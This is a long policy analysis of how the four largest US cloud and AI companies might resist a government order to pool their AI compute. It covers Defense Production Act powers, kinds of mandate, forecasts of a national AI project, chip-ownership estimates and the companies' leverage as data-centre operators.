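# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta Could Resist an Order to Pool AI Compute

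## What a compute pooling mandate would demand, and from whom

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that modern AI models run on. Developers need it to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers against a huge body of data and can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, then takes more compute every day for as long as people use it. The chips sit in servers in data centres, which are large buildings or campuses with the power, cooling and cabling that the servers need.

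A compute pooling mandate is a legally binding government demand that companies give a single shared project their compute or control over it. In most scenarios, that project is a national programme to build very advanced AI. An order that a cloud company serve the weather service first would also be binding, but it would not be a pooling mandate because it would only give one customer priority.

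Companies own different makes of chip, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how much computing power each company has. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates who owns the world's AI chips, converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak speed, not memory or the links between chips. Both help determine whether many chips can train one large model together, so anyone hoping to pool several companies' chips would have to consider them too.

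### The four companies and the labs inside them

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers, the companies that build and run the largest data centre networks. The term usually covers Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, though some people add Oracle. The first four also train their own large AI models, though not equally well. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains the most capable models, whether it is independent or part of a larger company.

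Alphabet has Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Meta has Meta Superintelligence Labs and an older research group, FAIR. Microsoft has Microsoft AI, and Amazon has a group that releases models under the name Nova. In early 2026 Epoch AI judged the labs at Google and Meta to be much more advanced than those at Microsoft or Amazon, and presumed that they use much more compute. If that still holds, Alphabet and Meta would lose much more from an order to merge the labs than Microsoft and Amazon, which matter to a pooling project mainly because they own chips.

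Microsoft and Amazon also matter because they rent compute to other AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent labs, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Both labs have reportedly wanted their own hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. But going by Epoch AI's account, an order to surrender chips would have yielded few from either lab. The government could take models and staff from the labs, but it would have to get the compute from the companies that rent it to them.

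A mandate addressed only to these four companies would miss some compute. Before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's xAI owned most of the compute it used, and dozens of smaller cloud companies also hold chips.

### Why a lab inside a conglomerate is a different target

An independent lab uses its compute only to build and serve AI models. Alphabet uses the same stock of chips to train Gemini, serve outside cloud customers, choose advertisements and write the AI summaries above Google's search results. Meta has no cloud business, but the systems that pick which posts and advertisements its users see now run on large models of their own. Both companies credit AI for recent growth in advertising, their traditional business.

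There is no public breakdown of how the chips divide among these uses. Epoch AI sorts hyperscalers' use of compute into cloud rental, in-house labs and AI in the companies' own products, and says it cannot tell which is largest. Officials drafting an order would lack the same information. If they demanded "the AI compute of Alphabet", they would have to specify which chips they meant, and Alphabet would know far better than they did how each chip was being used. If they demanded a quantity instead, the company could choose where to cut and would not have to start with its own lab.

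How far the harm spreads also depends on which company loses chips. Anthropic may be training a model on the chips that the government takes from Amazon's cloud, so a mandate that names one company can stop work at another. If the government takes chips from Meta, the loss stays inside Meta, in its lab or its advertising. Google DeepMind supplies models to the rest of Alphabet, so a forced merger that removed the lab would also cut off the search engine's supply of models.

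### The Defense Production Act

To order pooling, a president would most likely use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand the production of things that national defence requires. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including the power to obtain information from businesses and to form voluntary agreements with industry. Administrations have used the act for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

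In practice, Title I works through priority ratings, which agencies assign to contracts or purchase orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System regulations. An agency can also specify a delivery date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously dislocating the civilian market. How far this test applies to time on a company's chips is legally disputed.

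Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and renewals sometimes come late. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place rated orders under some contracts that already carry a rating. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, after which Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 and then, in December, to 30 September 2026. President Trump invoked it again in October 2026 to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*), so the administration was treating it as in force. In April 2026, a House committee had voted 41–0 for a renewal bill that would confine Title I to declared emergencies and natural disasters. Under that bill, a president would have to declare an emergency before ordering anyone to put AI work first.

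### Four demands of rising severity

Suppose a cloud company owns a million H100-equivalents, rents 600,000 of them to customers and uses the rest itself.

The mildest mandate would put the project's orders first in the queue. If the project asked for 50,000 H100-equivalents from the first of next month, the company would have to supply them even if every chip was busy. The company would keep its data centres, run them with its own staff and be paid under the contract. It would also decide which customer or in-house team had to wait. But because it could not refuse the project's orders, it could no longer promise anyone else a firm date. This is the demand closest to what Title I already does with ordinary goods.

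A reserved share goes further because the company must keep the capacity free even when the project has no work to run. If the government reserves 30 per cent, that means 300,000 H100-equivalents. The company still owns and operates everything and controls the other 70 per cent, but it can no longer sell the reserved part or include it in its own plans. A share of a few per cent would be a nuisance, while a very large one could determine who is able to train frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the DPA also gives the president power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A government project that used this power to monopolise the necessary compute could in effect ban large training runs everywhere else without formally taking over any lab, though she adds that whether this would work in practice is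 contested.

At the next level the government takes control of whole data centres. Officials, or a contractor they appoint, decide which programs run on the site, who may enter and when the machines stop for maintenance. The company keeps legal title, its debts and presumably a claim to payment. Some data centres serve as collateral for loans, and outside investors own part of others, as they are to do at Meta's Hyperion site. An order to Meta would therefore also affect lenders and investors who have nothing to do with AI policy. Title II of the 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to take over whole sites would therefore need another source of legal authority.

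The most severe demand is a forced merger, in which separate labs must combine their staff, models and compute in one organisation. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a scenario of this type, in which the government centralises work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) in a single project under its direct control. The parent company keeps its other businesses but loses its researchers, trained models and place in the race to build better ones. Some of that loss could not be undone, because rivals would still know how the company's models work even if the government returned its data centres after five years. Staff would be harder to transfer than files, because they can resign.

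The ranking is by how much a company would permanently lose, which may not match how many chips would change hands. Merging the labs might leave Alphabet's advertising chips where they are, while taking control of a few of its largest sites could remove a large part of its fleet but leave Google DeepMind intact as an employer.

### What would not count as a mandate

The federal government has other ways to get compute or money from these companies, and people conflate them in public debate. They differ in whether the company can refuse and who decides how its chips are used.

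A company can refuse a voluntary contract if it dislikes the terms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, directs agencies to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. It also calls for contract clauses, "or other means", to ensure that no supplier can switch off or alter an AI system on which the military depends. An executive order on AI from the same month likewise calls on agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

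A government shareholding gives the state part of the profits and perhaps some votes, but a 5 per cent stake does not let it redirect a company's servers. The United States already holds 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Asked on 28 September 2026 about shares in the frontier labs, Trump answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By then, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly suggested that every leading AI company give the government 5 per cent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times).

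Taxes take a company's wealth without directing its operations. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that the companies would pay in stock (Fortune, 2026). It would legally be a tax but would in effect force the companies to make the government a shareholder, without pooling any of their compute.

Full nationalisation transfers the whole company, including its advertising business. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for it in October, and Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in June that he had been warning technology leaders of it for six months. Trump ruled it out in the September interview. Most mandates would stop well short of nationalisation, since even a company that lost control of its data centres would still belong to its shareholders. The most demanding mandates are harder to distinguish from it. An independent lab's whole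 business is its models and the people who build them, so a forced merger would effectively nationalise the lab if the government ran the merged organisation.

### The position in December 2026

No order of any of the four kinds was on the public record in early December 2026. The nearest federal step on compute came in the June memorandum, where the White House gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for "adequate access to advanced computing resources" across the national security agencies. The roadmap is to include new high-security computing facilities, if Congress provides the money. The plan is to commission capacity, and it does not require Microsoft or anyone else to give up theirs.

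The administration has used the DPA freely in 2026, but not to pool compute. In April it issued determinations on grid equipment and large energy projects under Title III, the part of the act under which the government pays companies. Sofi's *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (2026) connects these determinations with the power needs of data centres. In June the administration used the act for munitions, after the war with Iran had run down American stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In October it used the act for oil. An emergency electricity order that month affected data centres directly by letting a power distributor move very large customers onto back-up supplies if needed, according to Combs's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). Such an order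 can interrupt a data centre's supply from the grid, but it gives the government no control over what the machines compute.

AI companies have faced federal compulsion before, in a weaker form. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of very large training runs and disclose the results of certain safety tests, but it did not require them to give up any chips. The DPA came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the government's use of the company's models. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press explainer, covers that dispute.

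The public record may be incomplete, since the June memorandum also provides for a classified annex. But Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all report to shareholders every quarter, and a company that lost a large part of its capacity to the government would struggle to keep the loss out of its accounts for long.

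## What forecasters and advocates expect the companies to do

No large American technology company has yet responded to a pooling order, so anyone who predicts or plans a national AI project has to guess how Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would react. Most of these guesses take up a few sentences of a much longer text. In the two best-known forecasts of a single American project, the companies cooperate; they get defence contracts in one, and their chief executives get a share of control in the other.

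### Agreement under pressure

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that once officials see superintelligence coming, meaning AI much smarter than people, they will not leave it to a start-up. He doubts they will need to seize anything and expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the big cloud companies, the AI labs and the government form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the Pentagon deals with it much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He writes that the labs will "voluntarily" merge, using the quotation marks himself, and compares the merger to the voluntary commitments that AI labs made to the White House in 2023.

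In Aschenbrenner's account, no company refuses, perhaps because the companies stand to gain so much. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the companies return to developing civilian products once the danger has passed. Aschenbrenner points out that Boeing used what it had learned from military bombers to build the 707 airliner. A cloud company might well like those terms. But a defence contractor keeps its factories, while Aschenbrenner also wants the project to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells), which would include chips the companies already use for something else. The 2023 commitments are also a weak precedent, because the labs didn't give up any chips or staff under them. He writes that how everyone would get from there to a merged national lab is "a story for another day".

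Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay's dated forecasts with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or had some evidence for them. The political forecasts had done much worse. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions in funding, and the government had not used the DPA for such a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he may still be right, but the companies have shown little sign of volunteering.

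*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a much fuller account of the bargaining. Its leading American lab is the fictional OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. By July 2027 the other American AI companies have fallen behind and are pushing for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but the president has already sided with OpenBrain. In August the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centres under the DPA and give them to OpenBrain. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent, against DeepCent's 10 per cent. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and adds that the government could perhaps buy them off by including them.

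In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain shuts down its best model as too dangerous, loses ground to China, and needs the extra compute to protect its lead. The president negotiates with the heads of the rival companies, who want to keep their power and think poorly of OpenBrain's safety record. They agree to "support, rather than resist" the plan. The president then uses the DPA to effectively close the advanced AI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies bring no lawsuits and accept token payments, although they could have held out for enormous ones. In return, their leaders and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and five to ten technology executives sit on its oversight committee alongside a similar number of officials.

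Even if everyone consents, much of the compute stays outside the pool. In the scenario, American companies hold 70 per cent of the world's compute, and 50 of those percentage points lie outside OpenBrain at the start. The order moves 30 of the 50 into the pool. The other 20, or two-fifths, sit in small clusters, serve critical purposes, or would be too hard to gather and secure.

Another gap in the bargain is that the president wins the consent of the people who run the AI companies, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to everything and still have few data centres to hand over, because they rent most of their compute. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets its first 20 per cent with the help of a large cloud provider, but the provider plays no part in the talks. At Alphabet or Meta, the chief executive could speak for both the lab and the chips. The shareholders would then receive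 a token payment while the chief executive received a seat on the committee, and it is not obvious why they would accept that.

Employees mount the only successful resistance in this part of the story. In October 2027 the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense staff protests.

### Plans that would leave the companies their machines

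The scenario describes this deal as a form of "soft nationalization". Other forecasters use the phrase for something much milder, because they take the companies' resistance seriously. They expect officials to increase their control over the labs step by step, through measures ranging from resident inspectors and checks on customers to licences for large training runs and government seats on the board. A full takeover would be the last resort. Microsoft, Google and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, they have planned their future around advanced AI models, and their labs are closely tied to the rest of the business. A government that tried to take the labs would wreck those plans, sink the share prices and face a huge legal and political fight. These forecasters therefore expect it to ask for less and usually get what it needs.

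Inspectors and licences would help a government that was worried about secrecy or safety, but they would not add chips to a national project. For that, officials would have to control how the companies allocate their compute, and soft nationalisation would then start to resemble a reserved share of capacity. The step-by-step approach might also meet less resistance than its proponents expect a takeover to meet, because no single step would be worth a major fight to the companies.

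A project could avoid most of this by building its own data centres. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI, conclude that it would have to. They spent a year on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab executives and people who design and build data centres. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Harris and Harris argue that existing facilities are too exposed, because key components come from China, which could have tampered with them, and because proper security has to be built in from the start. The government might therefore need to break ground within months on a secure site drawing about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They leave open whether it should nationalise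 the labs or hire them as contractors.

If they are right, a hyperscaler's refusal to give up any server it now runs might barely affect the project, and the company might even get the building contract. But new buildings need chips, and the four companies are among the largest buyers of those. If a president gave the project first call on new chips, Microsoft or Meta would lose machines it had expected to install next year. The companies would still have strong reasons to resist, but the dispute would be about chip deliveries.

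Harris and Harris also heard accounts that don't fit well with the smooth merger Aschenbrenner predicts. One former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that its leaders tolerated poor security because they expected a minor penalty at most. Both accounts come from former employees and concern labs rather than cloud companies. Still, they describe organisations that were already keeping officials at a distance when officials could have been seeking nothing more than information.

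The AI Futures Project has moved away from the single project, at least in what it recommends. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose an international deal under which all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders. In their scenario, the United States and China reach agreement in 2029, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. They stress that this is a recommendation and they do not expect governments to follow it. The leading labs would remain separate companies but would lose their secrets, and with them most of their lead, so they would have their own reasons to object.

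*AI 2040* suggests that the heads of the leading labs may keep racing partly because each trusts himself with great power more than he trusts his rivals. An executive who feels that way will be slow to hand his models to a project that a rival runs. *AI 2040* also recommends testing a policy by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds, and says most AI proposals fail this test. In *AI 2027*, the pooling plan succeeds only once the rival executives have agreed to it, so it might fail if they refuse.

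The philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively favours an arrangement that would give the companies even less to resist. In his "open global investment" model, one or more ventures develop advanced AI, investors from many countries can buy into them, and a government sets the rules and provides some assurances. He thinks the present system is already close to this model.

### Public ownership, with or without payment

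People who want the state to own AI outright have mostly written about OpenAI and Anthropic, and about what their investors deserve. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026 by Schneier and the writer Nathan E. Sanders, proposes waiting for the two labs to fail. The government would then turn their research and products into something like national laboratories, and run their computing as a utility with local or regional ownership and regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would receive civil service pay.

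This plan depends mostly on timing, because a lab that has run out of money cannot fight for long, and its leaders might welcome a return to their original mission. The companies that rent data centres to the labs would be in a stronger financial position. Schneier and Sanders do not discuss what Amazon or Microsoft would do when the new utility needed those data centres. They could refuse to sell them, or they could charge the government what the labs used to pay.

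The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to confiscate AI companies without waiting for a failure or paying the owners. He returned to the subject in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) because many readers had taken his October column, published three days earlier, for a bailout plan. One reader had pointed him to the large sums France paid industry for its nationalisations in the 1980s, which Ackerman does not want to repeat. He writes that the owners should "get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it", and that the DPA can be "the lever of victory". In an earlier piece, Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he argued that only the state is strong enough to take on the AI billionaires, but granted that the DPA is "a messy law".

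Of these writers, Ackerman comes closest to expecting open conflict. His terms would help cause it, because a company that will get nothing for complying has little to lose by fighting to the end. His terms also fit the law poorly, since companies get paid for the orders they fill under Title I.

The companies could easily find arguments against a pooling order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, says in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that demands for central control recur with every big new technology, each time in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), mocks Trump's supporters for spending years calling Democrats socialists and then cheerfully handing the government stakes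 in private companies. A Republican president who ordered pooling would hear both complaints, and the charge of hypocrisy would be harder to dismiss in front of Republican voters.

Industry leaders disagree about how likely a takeover is. Sam Altman said in early 2026 that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though he called a close partnership with governments very important. Alex Karp of Palantir was more worried, and complained in the June interview covered by Fortune that too many of his peers were relaxed about nationalisation because they thought America would never do it. If he was right, some of the companies may not have thought much about how they would resist.

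### The argument that resistance makes pooling infeasible

The sceptics' case against pooling rests on four premises. If all four are true, a president would either fail to make the companies pool their compute or expect to fail and not try. If any one is false, the argument does not hold, although that alone would not make pooling likely.

1. A pool needs the hyperscalers' machines, because nobody could replace them quickly. Against this, Harris and Harris think a serious project needs new, secure data centres anyway, and Aschenbrenner expects the government to build a trillion-dollar cluster.

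2. The companies would lose by giving the machines up, since their other businesses depend on them too. But the loss depends on the terms, and a company whose own lab has fallen behind might prefer a well-paid government contract, or a place in the winning project, to carrying on alone.

3. The companies can block the order or delay it until it is useless, through the courts, through Congress or by dragging their feet at the data centres. The trouble is that a federal order normally stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, so the project could be using the chips for months before the company won its case.

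4. The government would not pay the price of overcoming them, which could include compensation, a falling stock market and disruption to every business that relies on their clouds. Yet in March 2020, as Aschenbrenner recalls, the country shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of a year's national output, which almost nobody would have predicted that January.

These premises are hard to judge one at a time because the same circumstances can strengthen one and weaken another. A government that believes it has months rather than years cannot wait for new data centers, so it needs the companies' machines more, but it will also accept more damage to get them. Paying the companies generously would reduce their reason to resist, but Congress would be more likely to object to the cost.

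## The leverage that comes from owning and running the data centres

The hyperscalers' leverage over a government in a hurry depends on who owns the chips, who uses them and who knows how to run them. These can be different companies. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the compute, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted the campus's compute would have to deal with all four companies.

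Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are the owners, operators and users of most of the chips in their fleets, although the three cloud companies share the use with their tenants. Owners can demand payment and go to court. Operators can withhold the staff and software that keep the machines working. Users have work that would stop if they lost the chips, and often customers who would complain.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

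Epoch AI estimates that the four companies and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A shorter Epoch AI summary gives about two-thirds, so the figure could easily be off by several points. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives the totals by company from the same research.

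| Company | AI compute owned at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about 5 million | Google Cloud, Google DeepMind, search and advertising |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | Cloud customers, including OpenAI; its own AI products |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Cloud customers, including Anthropic |
| Meta | about 2.25 million | Feeds and advertising; Meta Superintelligence Labs |
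| Oracle | just over 1 million | Cloud customers, including OpenAI |

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from the sellers' accounts. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates of who bought what. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta 224,000. Epoch then checks the result against each company's capital expenditure, which is the money it spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. It attributes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those companies. The estimate for Google's own chips, called TPUs, is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, but the true number could be between 3.1 million and 4.5 million. In all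 these figures, a chip is counted once its seller records the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

Compute use is harder to estimate than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and xAI about 0.6 million. OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable because the company has disclosed that its computing had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at that date. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips. OpenAI may well have used more compute than any other lab, though it owned very little of it.

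The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, probably less than half of the world's working total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that much of the rest went to second-tier AI developers, models that anyone can download, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that pick the posts and advertisements people see. A large pool would therefore take chips from a lot of work unrelated to frontier models.

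The labs are trying to depend less on the hyperscalers for data centres. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that it is developing its own data centre infrastructure partly for this reason (quoted in Klein, 2026, *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). It had also ordered $21 billion of TPUs by early 2026. If this continues, officials drafting an order in 2028 could get more chips directly from the labs than they could have in 2025, and the hyperscalers' refusal would matter a little less.

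### What taking half would displace

Suppose the government had taken half of the four companies' chips on the last day of 2025. The companies had about 13.2 million H100-equivalents in total, so the project would have received about 6.6 million. That is nearly four times what OpenAI was using and slightly more than the five leading labs were using combined.

This overstates the pool somewhat, because the 6.6 million includes chips still waiting to be installed, while OpenAI's 1.74 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide were operating at the time. The same proportion would reduce the pool to 5.3 million, which is still three times OpenAI's compute.

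Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud division. To hand over half, it could cut off all its outside AI customers, including Anthropic, and the business versions of Gemini, or it could keep those and stop Google DeepMind's research, the AI summaries above its search results and the models behind its advertising. Half of Microsoft's fleet is about 1.7 million, roughly as much as OpenAI uses from all its suppliers. Half of Amazon's is 1.25 million. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, held around 500,000 at the end of 2025, so taking all of it from Anthropic would supply only two-fifths of Amazon's share.

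Meta has no cloud customers to displace. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommender systems, though it has since shifted towards frontier AI. It could probably have supplied most of the compute demanded by closing its AI lab. If it kept the lab, it would have to go back to cruder ways of choosing what its users see, and its advertising revenue would fall.

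The companies have little idle capacity to offer instead. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply", according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year. If rented around the clock at $2 an hour each, the price Epoch AI assumes for 2025, 6.6 million H100s would earn about $116 billion a year. Newer chips are cheaper to rent per unit of computing, so the real loss would be smaller, but still tens of billions of dollars.

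Some of the displaced customers would be federal agencies. In 2022 the Pentagon divided its main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon and Microsoft also run separate data centres for classified work. Most of what agencies do in the cloud, such as email and databases, runs on ordinary servers, so an order limited to AI chips wouldn't affect it, though an order to take over whole sites might. The government's AI systems are more exposed. When the Pentagon launched its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, the first model on it was Google's Gemini. Officials would presumably exempt systems like that, but they would have to ask the companies which chips the systems run on.

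A company that could choose which services to cut might cut the ones the public would notice most. Americans call this the Washington Monument syndrome, after a National Park Service director who answered a budget cut in 1969 by closing popular sites. Officials could prevent some of this by listing protected services in the order, but they would then be deciding how individual services, such as Google Search, should run.

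### Keeping the machines running

Large clusters break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Meta's biggest model on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly by hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant manual intervention. The software was Meta's and its engineers maintained it, so anyone who took over the cluster without the software and the engineers would have needed substitutes from the first day.

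Google would be the hardest of the four to replace as an operator. Nearly four-fifths of its compute comes from TPUs, which it designed, connects with its own networking equipment and schedules with in-house software. Microsoft and Meta rely mainly on Nvidia chips, which Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI also run by the hundred thousand, so the government could hire another company to run them. Amazon falls somewhere in between because it uses both Nvidia chips and its own Trainium chips.

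Google is giving up some of this advantage. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet told investors in October 2026 that building up inventory for TPU system sales had reduced its cash flow. The TPUs Anthropic has bought appear to be going to a site that another firm is developing. Once several outside companies can run TPUs, Google will lose much of its power to obstruct a project by refusing to help.

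The pool would also combine different kinds of chips. Half of Google's TPUs would supply about 2 million of the pool's 6.6 million H100-equivalents, and programs written for Nvidia chips need reworking before they run well on TPUs or Trainium. But Anthropic already rents all three kinds, so a project that included its engineers would have people who know how to rework them.

The distance between data centres also gives the companies some protection. The Abilene campus, Oracle's largest project in 2025, held about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. The half-fleet pool would fill thirteen campuses of that size, and many of its chips are in smaller ones, some of them abroad. Chips at different sites can't easily train one model together, because the links between sites are much slower than the links inside them. But labs also use compute for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used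 about half of its compute to serve users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A project could put its biggest training run on one or two large campuses and spread its other work across the remaining sites.

Staff could resign, or they could stay and do only what they were told. Officials would struggle to prove that staff were holding back, because a cluster that delivers 80 per cent of its normal output when repairs take longer looks much like one with a bad batch of chips. Across a pool of half the companies' fleets, a 20 per cent shortfall would amount to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

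How likely foot-dragging is depends on the form of the order. If Microsoft keeps running its own data centres and the government pays it for each hour of computing, slow repairs cost Microsoft money. If officials send in a contractor to run them, Microsoft earns nothing from the contractor's success and might not mind if it failed. A government worried about foot-dragging therefore has a reason to leave the companies in charge of their machines, even if it could legally remove the companies.

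### Can coercion ruin a data centre as it might ruin a lab?

Compulsion may destroy what the government wants. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* gives the fullest version of this argument. jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, wrote the essay after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. It assumes that a determined government can get whatever legal powers it needs, and asks what the government would have left after using them.

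The essay imagines a scenario after the dispute in which officials first force Anthropic to supply an existing model on their terms. Within three months that model is no longer the best available, so they demand the newest one. When it refuses some military tasks, they make the lab retrain it. Staff start going home earlier and writing more memos to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave, and the resulting reorganisations slow down people outside the government's project. Investors begin to price in political risk, so the lab struggles to raise money for the compute it has promised to buy. The government provides loan guarantees in return for board seats, more reports and more security clearances. It ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

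jhallard attributes the steep decline to how labs work. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a better model, so success depends on what a small number of researchers know and how hard they are willing to work. A lead also tends to grow, because the best model attracts users, whose activity provides revenue and training data, and because it helps the lab's own programmers build the next model faster. If coercion slows a lab even slightly, the lab starts to lose these advantages, which slows it further.

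The real dispute has so far gone better for Anthropic than the one in the essay, where investors take fright before the government has seized a single chip. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA and then labelled it a supply-chain risk, but the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. It also signed large new compute deals with Amazon and Google in April. The threat did not frighten off customers or suppliers, but that is little evidence of what would happen if the government forced a lab to retrain a model against its will, which is the step that drives researchers out in the essay.

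Data centres lack most of what makes a lab fragile. Operators follow established procedures, many thousands of people know the work, and it is easy to check whether a rack of chips is running. jhallard accepts much of this. A rival lab would know at once what to do with more GPUs, and existing capacity could change hands within weeks if the new user could run it, whereas nobody can seize researchers' knowledge. Hardware also lasts longer than a lead in AI. Alphabet estimates the useful life of its servers at six years and that of its data centres at seven to forty years. The argument that running data centres gives a company leverage fits Google's TPU fleet better than the other companies' fleets, because it depends on specialists who would be hard to replace.

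Without new chips, even a seized fleet that worked perfectly would soon lose much of its importance. The half-fleet pool's 6.6 million H100-equivalents were a third of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled that year, and Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth in 2026. At that rate, a pool that received no new chips would hold about 11 per cent of the world total after one year and 4 per cent after two. To maintain the pool's share, the government would have to keep adding chips, by redirecting new deliveries or paying for its own, or else rely on the companies to keep investing.

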